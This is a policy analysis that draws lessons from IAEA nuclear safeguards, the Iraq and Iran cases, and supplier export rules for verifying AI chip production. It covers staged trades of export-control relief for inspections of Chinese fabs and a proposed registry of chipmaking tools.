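Nuclear safeguards began as checks on what suppliers had sold, and they took more than thirty years to cover everything nuclear in a state. From the 1970s, most states agreed to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, whoever had supplied it. But inspectors didn't get strong powers to look for undeclared material until the late 1990s, after they had missed a weapons programme in Iraq. A treaty on AI chips that started from toolmakers' records would also have to extend its rules to home-built machines, and then find any that a state had not declared.

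### Safeguards that followed the sale

Before the IAEA had a working inspection system, some states that exported nuclear equipment checked how the buyers used it. Exporters and buyers later asked the IAEA to take over these checks. Its first rules, in 1961, covered only reactors below 100 megawatts. By 1968 the IAEA had extended them to larger reactors, plants that make fuel, and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. It published the expanded rules as *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/66.

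An agreement under INFCIRC/66 lists particular items, such as a reactor or a shipment of nuclear fuel, and the state promises not to use them for any military purpose. Most items are on the list because a supplier made safeguards a condition of the sale. A state can also volunteer a facility it built itself.

Safeguards then spread from the listed items to whatever they produce. Plutonium from a safeguarded reactor comes under safeguards, and so does any plutonium the state later makes using that plutonium. When a reactor outside safeguards burns a mixture of safeguarded and other fuel, the rules can place a proportionate share of its plutonium under safeguards. If safeguarded fuel supplies 20% of the fissionable isotopes, 20% of the plutonium made there comes under safeguards.

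Israel shows how much such an agreement can leave out. The IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) lists two research reactors there, several laboratories and a pilot plant for extracting uranium. The IAEA applied safeguards only to the smaller, 5-megawatt reactor and to some heavy water that the United States had supplied. The agreement did not cover the 26-megawatt reactor in the Negev desert.

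Applied to chipmaking, INFCIRC/66 rules would cover an imported scanner and every wafer that passed through it, including wafers later processed on domestic tools. They would not cover wafers processed only on domestic tools. A state could therefore use its imported scanners for phone processors and reserve its domestic scanners for AI chips without breaking the agreement.

### Everything in the territory

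The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970. Its nuclear-weapon states are the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards. In 1972 the IAEA published a model for their safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153).

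Under such a comprehensive agreement, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether in its territory or elsewhere under its control. The IAEA keeps a single inventory of this material "irrespective of its origin", so uranium enriched in a plant of the state's own design counts the same as imported fuel. The agreement leaves out uranium mines, and it lets a state withdraw material for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine reactors, after making an arrangement with the IAEA.

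The state first sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. While checking it, inspectors can visit any place where the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is nuclear material.

After that, the system resembles the accounts of a warehouse. Each plant has one or more "material balance areas", and the operator records everything that enters or leaves them. From time to time it also measures what is actually there. The difference between the books and the measurement is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

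$$\text{MUF} = (\text{starting stock} + \text{additions} - \text{removals}) - \text{measured stock}$$

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 38. It should have 102 kilograms. If the measured amount is 101.5, either half a kilogram is missing or the measurements are slightly wrong. The IAEA therefore states this difference, called material unaccounted for (MUF), together with its limits of accuracy.

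Routine inspections check whether the state's reports, the operator's records and the material itself agree. Inspectors make their own measurements and use seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge between visits. But on routine inspections they can go only to "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed on in advance. The agreement also limits inspection time, for example to 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor.

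The IAEA can seek a special inspection if the state's information isn't enough for it to do its job. This inspection may include places beyond those the agency routinely inspects. The state has to agree to the extra access. If it refuses, the dispute can go to arbitration. In urgent cases the Board of Governors, a body of IAEA member states, can call on the state to act without delay.

### How much must inspectors be able to detect?

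Inspectors can't notice every missing gram, so they need to know how large a loss they must detect, and how quickly. INFCIRC/153 called for timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material but gave no figures. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture.

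"Timely" depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Inspectors therefore have to check plutonium metal much more often than fresh reactor fuel.

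A treaty on AI chips would need similar figures. They could be based on how many chips a state would need to break the treaty's limit on training. The earlier estimates were 16 H100s for the strictest proposed limit and about 16,000 for the loosest. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fairly stable, but algorithmic progress would keep reducing the number of chips needed. If that number fell threefold each year, the rate cited earlier, a threshold of 16,000 chips would have to drop to about 600 after three years to guard against the same capability.

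The threshold for scanners would probably have to be one, since a single modern machine might print enough chips to reach even the loosest limit in days. Inspectors would therefore need an exact count of the scanners, whereas the IAEA can tolerate small discrepancies in a plutonium plant.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In 1989 the IAEA knew of four nuclear facilities in Iraq: two research reactors, an experimental plant for making fuel and a separate store. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly next door to the buildings they had been visiting (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning et al., *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, 2010).

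Iraq had had a comprehensive agreement since 1972, and it broke that agreement by concealing nuclear material the agreement covered. The IAEA had no good way to find this material. On routine inspections its staff could visit only agreed points in declared facilities, and Iraq did not have to tell them much about nuclear work anywhere else. Without information about other sites, inspectors had little basis for demanding a special inspection.

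The rules also required a state to send the IAEA preliminary design information about a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. A state could therefore build most of an enrichment plant before it had to tell the IAEA that the plant existed.

Iraq's declaration could therefore pass every routine check and still leave out a weapons programme. Inspectors who checked only declared chip fabs could likewise miss undeclared ones.

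### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1992 the IAEA's board asked states to provide design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear facility. In 1993 the IAEA started a wider review, called Programme 93+2, to find ways of checking whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the review's proposals needed new legal powers, which states negotiated from July 1996 to April 1997. The board approved these powers in May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol, which a state accepts as an addition to its existing agreement.

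The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints the text. Under the protocol, a state has to declare much more than its nuclear material. Its declaration includes:

- a description of every building on each nuclear site, with a map
- nuclear research that the government funds or controls, even if it uses no nuclear material
- uranium mines, and certain stocks of uranium and thorium that are not yet pure enough for fuel
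- plans for developing its nuclear industry over the next ten years.

States must provide most of this information within 180 days and update it each year. The protocol also requires them to report how much of certain nuclear equipment they manufacture.

The protocol also requires supplier states to report every three months which listed equipment they have exported and where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can then ask the buyer's government to confirm the delivery. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the IAEA had proposed reporting and verification of both imports and exports, but states agreed only to report exports, without systematic checks.

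Inspectors also gained "complementary access". They can visit any place on a nuclear site, including buildings like the ones Iraq used, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. They can also visit other declared locations, such as laboratories that handle no nuclear material, to resolve a question or inconsistency in the declaration. However, the protocol forbids the IAEA from checking the declared information "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors choose where to look, and they usually have to give the state a chance to explain a discrepancy before they ask for access.

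The third new power is environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil and water, and laboratories search the samples for traces of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes can show whether someone has enriched uranium nearby or separated plutonium from used fuel. The Congressional Research Service (2017) describes this as a power to take samples at any location, but the text is slightly weaker, because a state that cannot provide access to a location may offer an adjacent one or satisfy the IAEA by other means.

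States can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons. They can't use it to stop inspectors from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This suggests a rule for chip fabs that would let owners cover a machine's settings but not stop inspectors from counting the machines.

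When the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in a state with both agreements, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first reached this conclusion in 1999. The conclusion is a judgement based on everything the IAEA knows, and the agency acknowledges that it cannot provide absolute assurance.

The record since then appears good. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found no known major failures, as of 2023, in states that had accepted both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol. But only a few states are known to have attempted serious violations under the strongest nuclear verification systems, and the record would not include any programme that had stayed hidden.

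The protocol also applies only to states that accept it. By March 2009, 85 non-nuclear-weapon states had done so, according to Rosenthal and colleagues. Those that had not included Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico, all of which had more than one nuclear facility.

### What the suppliers demanded

From the start, the NPT barred its members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards covered the material involved. But this rule did not require the buyer to accept safeguards on anything else, so a state outside the treaty could buy a reactor under safeguards and run another one without them.

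In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Several exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. In 1992 the group agreed that its members would sell reactors, fuel and other specialised nuclear items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state accepted comprehensive safeguards, which cover its whole nuclear industry and not just the imported items.

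The suppliers' 1992 rule is the closest nuclear precedent for trading chipmaking tools for inspection. Allied governments could refuse to sell or service scanners for any fab in a country unless that country admitted inspectors to all its fabs. But the 1992 rule came 22 years after the NPT took effect, when most states had already accepted comprehensive safeguards. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspection system that year. Suppliers may still have influenced these three countries, since the United States and some other suppliers had adopted similar rules on their own before 1992.

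The rule has not persuaded India, Israel or Pakistan to accept comprehensive safeguards. All three could continue their nuclear programmes without the reactors and fuel they were giving up. They also wanted to keep nuclear weapons, so better terms might not have persuaded them either. But their refusal suggests that a supplier's condition has little influence on a state that can make what it most needs at home. China would be in that position once its fabs could do without foreign scanners.

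Suppliers can also abandon a condition when they want something else more. In 2008 the group exempted India, a decision that required every member's consent. The United States had urged the exemption because it wanted India as a strategic partner. India promised to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. Its agreement with the IAEA lists the civilian facilities individually, much as agreements did under INFCIRC/66, and leaves out the military ones.

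Toolmakers' governments would face a similar temptation. The Netherlands would put much of ASML's business at risk if it insisted on inspections that China refused. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States would also have to agree on how much access is enough before they could adopt a shared rule.

### From plutonium to chips

Each part of the nuclear system has a rough equivalent in chipmaking, but none of them fits exactly.

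| Part of the system | Nuclear safeguards | Closest equivalent for chips | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | A supplied reactor under INFCIRC/66 | An imported scanner | The same scanner can print phone processors or AI chips |
| Material | Plutonium and uranium | Wafers and AI chips | Neither is radioactive, and silicon is common |
| Facility | Reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants | Fabs, packaging plants and toolmakers' factories | Much of their output has nothing to do with AI |
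| Supplier condition | Comprehensive safeguards in return for reactors and fuel | Inspection of all fabs in return for scanners and servicing | China is building its own substitutes |
| Detection goal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Enough chips to break the training limit, or one scanner | The number of chips falls as algorithms improve |

### Chips have no counterpart to fissile material

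The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors who track these materials can therefore detect most routes to a bomb, whatever equipment the state uses. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* adds that uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Nothing that goes into an AI chip has all these properties. High-bandwidth memory comes closest, since few companies make it, but a state with the right tools could make its own.

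Inspectors could still try to account for wafers by counting how many enter a fab and how many chips come out, but many chips on each wafer don't work, and only the fab knows exactly how many. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a year with 50 AI chips on each, and 62% of the chips work. If the fab reports 60%, it can hide 10,000 working chips. If each is a third as powerful as an H100, the hidden chips are equivalent to about 3,300 H100s. That is about 200 times the number needed to break the strictest training limit, and about a fifth of the number needed to break the loosest.

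Nuclear accounting has a similar weakness in large plants. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it only to within 1%, its accounts alone cannot rule out a loss of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore uses cameras, seals and design checks as well as accounts. In a fab, inspectors could watch the tests that separate good chips from bad ones and check that the owner destroys the rejects.

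Environmental sampling would be harder to replace. A speck of highly enriched uranium on a wall is evidence of what someone did in the building. Traces of silicon or photoresist would show that someone had made chips there, but probably not which chips. Inspectors would therefore depend more on masks, production records and the chips themselves, all of which a state can remove before a visit.

Chipmaking tools are easier to account for than plutonium. Scanners are large, expensive machines that can carry serial numbers, so inspectors can count them without measurement error, much as they count fuel assemblies at a reactor. Plutonium powder at a reprocessing plant has to be weighed. But a count of scanners shows only what a fab could make, which is less direct than measuring how much plutonium a state has for weapons.

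### Tools with mostly civilian customers

Nuclear power is also a civilian industry, and concerns about its trade secrets shaped the safeguards. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step in a process. Inspectors then check what goes into that area and what comes out. The state can also have inspectors read sensitive design documents on its own premises, so no copy leaves the country. A chip treaty could use both methods.

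The nuclear equipment lists would be a less useful model for an AI treaty. They cover items specially designed or prepared for nuclear use, and Rosenthal and colleagues point out that the protocol's lists contain no dual-use items, meaning equipment that also has other uses. Immersion scanners are dual-use. A list of only the tools specially designed for AI chips would be nearly empty. If the treaty instead covered every tool that could help make AI chips, inspectors would have to enter fabs that mainly make memory or chips for phones and cars.

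This would make a chip treaty more intrusive for ordinary industry than the nuclear rules. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues that, with enough preparation, the costs and the risk to secrets could fall to levels that states accepted in the nuclear case. That argument covers checks on AI chips in data centres, but not inspections of fabs and toolmakers' factories, where companies guard different secrets and a visit could interrupt production for many customers.

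### The leading powers were exempt

Comprehensive safeguards apply to states that have given up nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT don't have to accept them, though all five have voluntarily opened some civilian facilities. But Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that states could not have approved the Additional Protocol if these five had been unwilling to accept any of it. The United States accepted all of the protocol's measures, while China and Russia accepted only those concerning their links with non-nuclear-weapon states.

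An AI treaty could not exempt the United States and China, since they are the states it would most need to limit. The better precedents are the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Under some of these, each side told the other how many of the limited weapons it had and where they were, and let the other's inspectors check. But the treaties limited only weapons that were ready to use and did not make either side account for all its plutonium. The equivalent for AI would be to count the chips running in declared data centres but not how many more the state could make. To cover production as well, the United States and China would have to let each other carry out the kind of nationwide inspections that they require only of other states under nuclear safeguards.

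They would also have to agree on what to do when inspection failed. Rosenthal and colleagues write that states could tighten safeguards after 1991 partly because Iraq had just lost a war and had no influence over the IAEA's discussions. If inspectors found a hidden fab in China or the United States, that country would still have a say in any new rules, and under MIRI's draft treaty it would have a veto on the Executive Council.

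## Could export-control relief be exchanged for inspection access?

The allies could probably get some inspection of Chinese fabs in exchange for export-control relief, as long as they granted the relief in stages and could stop. On a small scale, the United States has already lifted restrictions on Chinese firms after Beijing let American officials visit them. But no deal between the two governments has covered both chipmaking tools and inspections, and in 2026 the United States kept controls on those tools out of the talks.

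### What each side could offer

The allies have five main things to offer. The table runs from the easiest to take back to the hardest.

| Offer | Value to China | What happens if the allies take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing and spare parts | High while fabs depend on foreign machines | The machines decline over months |
| Removal from restricted lists | High for firms such as Naura that want American parts | The firm loses its suppliers at once but keeps what it has bought |
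| AI chips | Uncertain, because Beijing has discouraged purchases | Delivered chips stay useful for a few years |
| Older immersion scanners | Moderate, because Chinese fabs already own many | Delivered scanners may run for years on grey-market parts |
| Newer immersion scanners | Very high | As with older ones, and Chinese toolmakers may have copied the design |

Servicing is the best opening offer, because China values it and the allies can stop it. ASML still services its scanners in China, so the offer there would be a promise to let it continue. That promise has value only because China has reason to fear a ban, such as the one in the original MATCH Act. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA can't currently service their tools in China's advanced fabs, so letting them return would be new relief.

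In exchange, the allies could ask for four kinds of access, from the least valuable to the most.

| Request | What the allies would learn | What they would still have if China ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of tools, fabs and chip stocks | China's own account, which they could compare with ASML's records | The declarations |
| Visits to toolmakers | How many machines China builds and who buys them | Production figures up to the last visit |
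| Visits to fabs | How many scanners each fab has, whoever built them | A verified count that slowly goes out of date |
| Continuous monitoring by cameras, seals or machine data | Whether anyone has moved a machine or changed its use | An unbroken record up to the day it stopped |

Visits to toolmakers rank below visits to fabs only because China still imports nearly all of its immersion scanners. Toolmaker visits will become more useful as Aishengna and other Chinese firms build more machines.

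### Nobody can recall a scanner

Once ASML has delivered a scanner to a fab in Shanghai, the Dutch government has no practical way to get it back. China could end inspections immediately by refusing inspectors entry. Whichever side goes first therefore takes a risk: China can keep the scanners and expel the inspectors if the allies deliver first, and the allies can keep what they learn and never deliver if China opens its fabs first.

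The size of the risk depends on whether the allies deliver the relief all at once or over time. Suppose they offer relief worth 100 to China in return for five years of inspections, and China loses 10 from each year of inspections. The allies could deliver scanners worth 100 at the start, or provide servicing worth 20 a year.

| China's net gain | Scanners worth 100 at the start | Servicing worth 20 a year |
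|---|---|---|
| Inspections last all five years | 50 | 50 |
| Inspections end after one year | 90 | 10 |

If the deal lasts, China gains 50 whether it receives scanners or servicing. But once it has the scanners, it gains another 40 by expelling the inspectors after a year. With servicing, it loses 40 by leaving early. The allies would therefore prefer to provide servicing, and China would prefer scanners. China could prefer scanners without planning to cheat, since they would also protect it if the allies broke the deal.

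If the deal has a fixed end, China has nothing more to gain from admitting inspectors once the servicing stops. The servicing therefore has to continue for as long as the allies want inspections.

### Ways to share the risk

The simplest remedy is to deliver in small batches and inspect between them. An interim nuclear agreement with Iran worked this way in 2014, so neither side risked much on any one step. Over six months, Iran received $4.2 billion of its frozen oil revenue in eight instalments, while it diluted or converted its most highly enriched uranium and the IAEA checked its progress.

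Another remedy is to grant permission for a limited time. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix, which have fabs in China, used to have standing American authorisation to bring in chipmaking tools. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a data-centre contractor's blog post, reports that they now receive annual licences instead. Washington can end this relief by letting the licences expire. That makes it the safest kind of relief for the allies, but it may also lose its value fastest, because a fab that could lose its supplier every January has a reason to buy Chinese machines. The allies could reduce this problem by promising to renew the licences unless inspectors reported a breach.

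Both sides could also suspend their restrictions only until a fixed date, so that the controls return automatically and neither side has to win a political fight to restore them. This can stop further sales and servicing, but it can't recover a scanner that has already been sold.

Finally, each side could leave a deposit with a third party. In the example above, China gains 40 by expelling the inspectors after a year, so the deposit it would lose by doing so would have to be more than 40. The allies could put up a similar sum, which China would receive if they stopped servicing without evidence of a breach.

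The difficulty is finding someone both sides trust to hold the money. In 2023 the United States let about $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil revenue move from South Korea to Qatar, for Iran to spend on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, American officials said they had agreed with Qatar to withhold the money from Iran for the time being. China would worry that a bank open to American pressure could do the same.

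### A four-stage schedule

An exchange could combine these remedies by starting with the relief that is easiest to stop. In the illustrative schedule below, each stage begins only after inspectors confirm the previous one. American and allied fabs would make the same declarations and accept the same visits, so China would also learn about those fabs.

| Stage | The allies provide | China provides | If the allies quit, China has gained | If China quits, the allies have gained |
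|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First six months | Servicing and parts, including from American toolmakers | A declaration of its fabs, scanners and toolmakers | Six months of repairs and any unused parts | A declaration to test against suppliers' records |
| 2. Next year | One-year suspensions of restrictions on named firms | One visit to every declared fab, to record each scanner | The parts and tools those firms bought | A verified count with serial numbers |
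| 3. Next two years | Older immersion scanners, in small batches for inspected fabs | Regular visits to fabs and toolmakers | The delivered scanners, without servicing | Two years of data on how fast China builds tools |
| 4. After that | Newer immersion scanners on lease, with servicing | Continuous monitoring | The leased scanners, which it could refuse to return | An unbroken record up to the day China quit |

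The allies risk little in the first two stages. If China quit at the end of stage 2, the allies would have a verified count of its declared scanners and would have delivered no new ones. China risks more, because it would have revealed its scanners' locations in exchange for repairs and temporary permissions.

From stage 3 onward, the allies give up things they can't recover. A batch of five older scanners would still add little to what China could do in secret, because China already owns far more scanners than a small hidden fab would need. Newer scanners are riskier because they could raise China's output of advanced chips and give its toolmakers better designs to copy. A lease would give the allies a legal claim to the machines, but they couldn't enforce it inside China.

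A cautious schedule is also slow. If it began in January 2027, stage 4 would start in mid-2030. UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion scanners between 2028 and 2031, so the allies' best offer might arrive when China no longer needed it. Shorter stages would bring that offer forward, but inspectors would have less time to check each stage. The allies could also stop at stage 2 and keep renewing the servicing and suspensions, though China might not consider these worth regular inspections.

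### What happened to the Iran agreement

The main precedent for trading economic relief for access is the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran promised to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100 for ten years. For fifteen years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to let inspectors monitor its production of centrifuge parts. In return, the other parties would lift or suspend most of their nuclear-related sanctions.

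Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, put some 13,000 centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring, and filled the core of a reactor at Arak with concrete. The relief began on 16 January 2016, the day the IAEA confirmed these steps. Iran could later take the centrifuges out of storage, but it could not reuse the reactor core.

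For more than three years, the IAEA reported that Iran was within the agreement's main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018, objecting that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles. By November, the United States had restored its sanctions.

Iran's aircraft orders show the difference between promised and delivered hardware. Its national airline had agreed to buy about 180 jets from Airbus and Boeing. Airbus had delivered three and Boeing none when Washington revoked the licences for the sales. Iran kept those three, but Western firms could no longer freely sell it spare parts.

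Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then reduced its compliance in steps. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began withholding recordings from the IAEA's cameras. It removed many of the cameras in June 2022. The IAEA lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production and said this could not be fully restored.

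The agreement also had a procedure for restoring United Nations sanctions, known as snapback. If a party complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany began the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as legally void.

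Snapback did not restore the inspectors' access. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran had then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. A wider war began in February 2026.

China would have good reason to conclude from the Iran agreement that compliance doesn't guarantee relief, because the next American president can end that relief. The allies could conclude that inspectors may lose some access once relief stops, and that automatic sanctions won't restore it. A deal on chipmaking tools would therefore need to benefit both sides often enough that neither relied on promises about the distant future. It might be somewhat more stable than the Iran agreement, because China can harm the United States in ways Iran could not.

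### China's rare earths

Rare earths, a group of metals used in making cars and semiconductors, are China's strongest counter-leverage. China began requiring licences to export several of them in April 2025. The resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). In October 2025, China announced much wider controls.

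Each government then suspended some of its controls in return for the other doing the same. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) sets out the terms. China suspended its October controls and promised general licences for rare earths and several other minerals. The United States cut some tariffs and suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025. This rule extends American restrictions to firms at least half owned by companies on certain restricted lists, including the Entity List. According to *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the United States suspended the rule in return for China delaying its mineral controls.

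The suspension matters for chipmaking tools because Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to acquire immersion scanners. But the White House's list of terms includes no declarations or inspections, and it leaves direct controls on tools in place.

The truce shows that Washington will ease export controls in exchange for concessions. But if Beijing can get an American rule suspended by releasing minerals, it has less reason to admit inspectors to its fabs. The allies would have to value inspection enough to ask for it ahead of minerals or soybeans.

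Both sides have kept part of the bargain. By November 2026, China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised that year but had made only a fraction of the other promised farm purchases, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said in the same report that China had learned to fulfil its promises "step by step". A staged exchange would suit that approach, but each stage would need a test that both sides could check, such as a visit to a named fab, which is easier to confirm than a general promise to ease mineral exports.

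### Visits to buyers, and the H200

The closest precedent for such an exchange is an older, smaller one involving the visits American officials have long made to foreign buyers to check how they use controlled goods. China often delayed these visits. In October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, it would put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days, it could move the buyer to the more severe Entity List.

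China then allowed more visits. The department took about two dozen Chinese firms off the Unverified List that December, and another 27 in August 2023. This worked partly because each firm could see what it would gain from a visit. But the officials were checking only particular American goods. They could not search for Chinese-made machines or visit buildings the buyer had not mentioned.

The United States attached different kinds of conditions when it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. Total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to American customers. An American laboratory had to test samples before export, and the Chinese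 buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely. The exporter also had to give the US government a list of remote users in China and several other countries.

Under these conditions, the United States would have learned something about who used the chips. But the conditions bound only the companies involved and didn't require Beijing to admit inspectors. Beijing also restricted purchases. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had issued some licences, but no H200s had reportedly reached China under the new policy, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Offering relief gives the United States no bargaining power if Beijing won't let Chinese companies buy the chips.

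### Three summits without tools

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they did not discuss chip export controls at the first meeting, in Beijing. CSIS reports that China announced an AI dialogue after the meeting, while the United States made no similar statement at the time.

Greer was more explicit before the September summit in Washington. He excluded controls on both AI chips and chipmaking equipment from the preparatory talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). These were the controls Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, instead proposed that each country warn the other about serious AI incidents. The two presidents agreed to set up a channel for these warnings, according to *Trump and Xi agree to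 set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue between China and the US took place within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This could make it easier to link AI verification to trade concessions later, because the same negotiators handle both. So far they have kept the two subjects separate.

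The truce was due to expire on 10 November, but in September the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) confirms that Washington also extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that China did the same for its October 2025 mineral controls. The threat that both sets of controls would return may have helped produce the extension, but it did not produce a broader deal.

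The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the AI dialogue would also cover methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's official summary of the meeting did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce, AsiaOne reports. New American restrictions on China's access to AI chips took effect on the day of the meeting. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they may extend the truce.

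### Who can promise relief?

An American president can ease most export controls without Congress. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the H200 rule took effect on the day it was published, with no advance notice or public comment. Because the next president could reverse such a rule just as quickly, China would find it hard to trust relief granted this way.

Relief would be more durable if Congress wrote it into law or the Senate approved it as part of a treaty by a two-thirds vote. President Obama's agreement with Iran had neither protection, which made it easier for Trump to leave. Even a treaty would give China only limited protection, since Trump withdrew in 2019 from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the Senate had approved. Congress is also moving towards tighter controls, and the MATCH Act could remove a president's power to relax some of them.

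The United States also can't promise chipmaking machines from allied countries by itself. The Netherlands has required export licences for ASML's newer immersion scanners since September 2023, and Japan has required them for 23 types of chipmaking tool since July 2023. Both governments would have to issue licences, and the United States would have to refrain from blocking the sales under its own rules.

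Stopping relief would take coordination too. If China expelled inspectors and only the United States responded, ASML could in principle keep supplying parts free of American controls. The three governments would need to agree beforehand which breaches would end servicing and who would decide whether one had occurred. Chatham House warns that Washington's changes to its chip policy already make it hard for the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to plan.

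### Should security controls be for sale?

Some former American officials, including Jake Sullivan, oppose any bargaining over these controls. The objection is that trading away a security control teaches a rival to create new threats and then demand concessions for removing them. The 2025 truce is some evidence for this, because China's mineral controls helped it get an American rule suspended.

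Bargaining can also weaken unrelated security policies. According to CSIS, in December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against telephone networks, because officials feared harming the trade deal. A deal that traded export-control relief for inspections might likewise make Washington reluctant to report what the inspectors found.

On the other hand, controls that are never lifted can only delay China. If Chinese toolmakers catch up in the 2030s, the allies will have lost their leverage without gaining any inspections. Refusing to trade any relief for access also gives Beijing no reason to open its fabs while it still needs allied machines.

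Export controls can be useful even if governments cannot trade them. IAPS credits them with greatly reducing China's output of AI chips, and a few years of delay could be valuable if governments used the time to agree on safety rules.

Offering servicing could partly resolve this dispute. It would carry some security risk because it would help China keep its existing machines running, but it would add far less new capacity than selling scanners. ASML's engineers would also continue to see the machines. The case for trading the newest scanners is much weaker, because China could keep and copy them after inspections ended.

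## How would a registry of Western and Chinese chipmaking tools work?

Toolmakers and the fabs that buy from them would both have to report each important chipmaking tool to the registry. If Naura reported delivering ten etching tools to Chinese fabs and the fabs reported receiving nine, the registry's staff would ask where the tenth was. ASML and its customers would follow the same rules. Unlike foreign suppliers' records, the registry would cover the tools that China builds for itself. But the staff could only compare reports, so they would miss a tool that both the toolmaker and the fab left out.

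### What researchers have proposed

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) comes closest to proposing such a registry. As part of a plan to let governments halt large AI training runs, it suggests that an international body keep a register of the equipment and parts most critical for making frontier chips. Toolmakers and fabs would submit declarations, and inspectors would visit both. "Mismatched inventories" would count as a violation, and the offender could lose access to regulated components, though this would have little effect on a state that made its own components.

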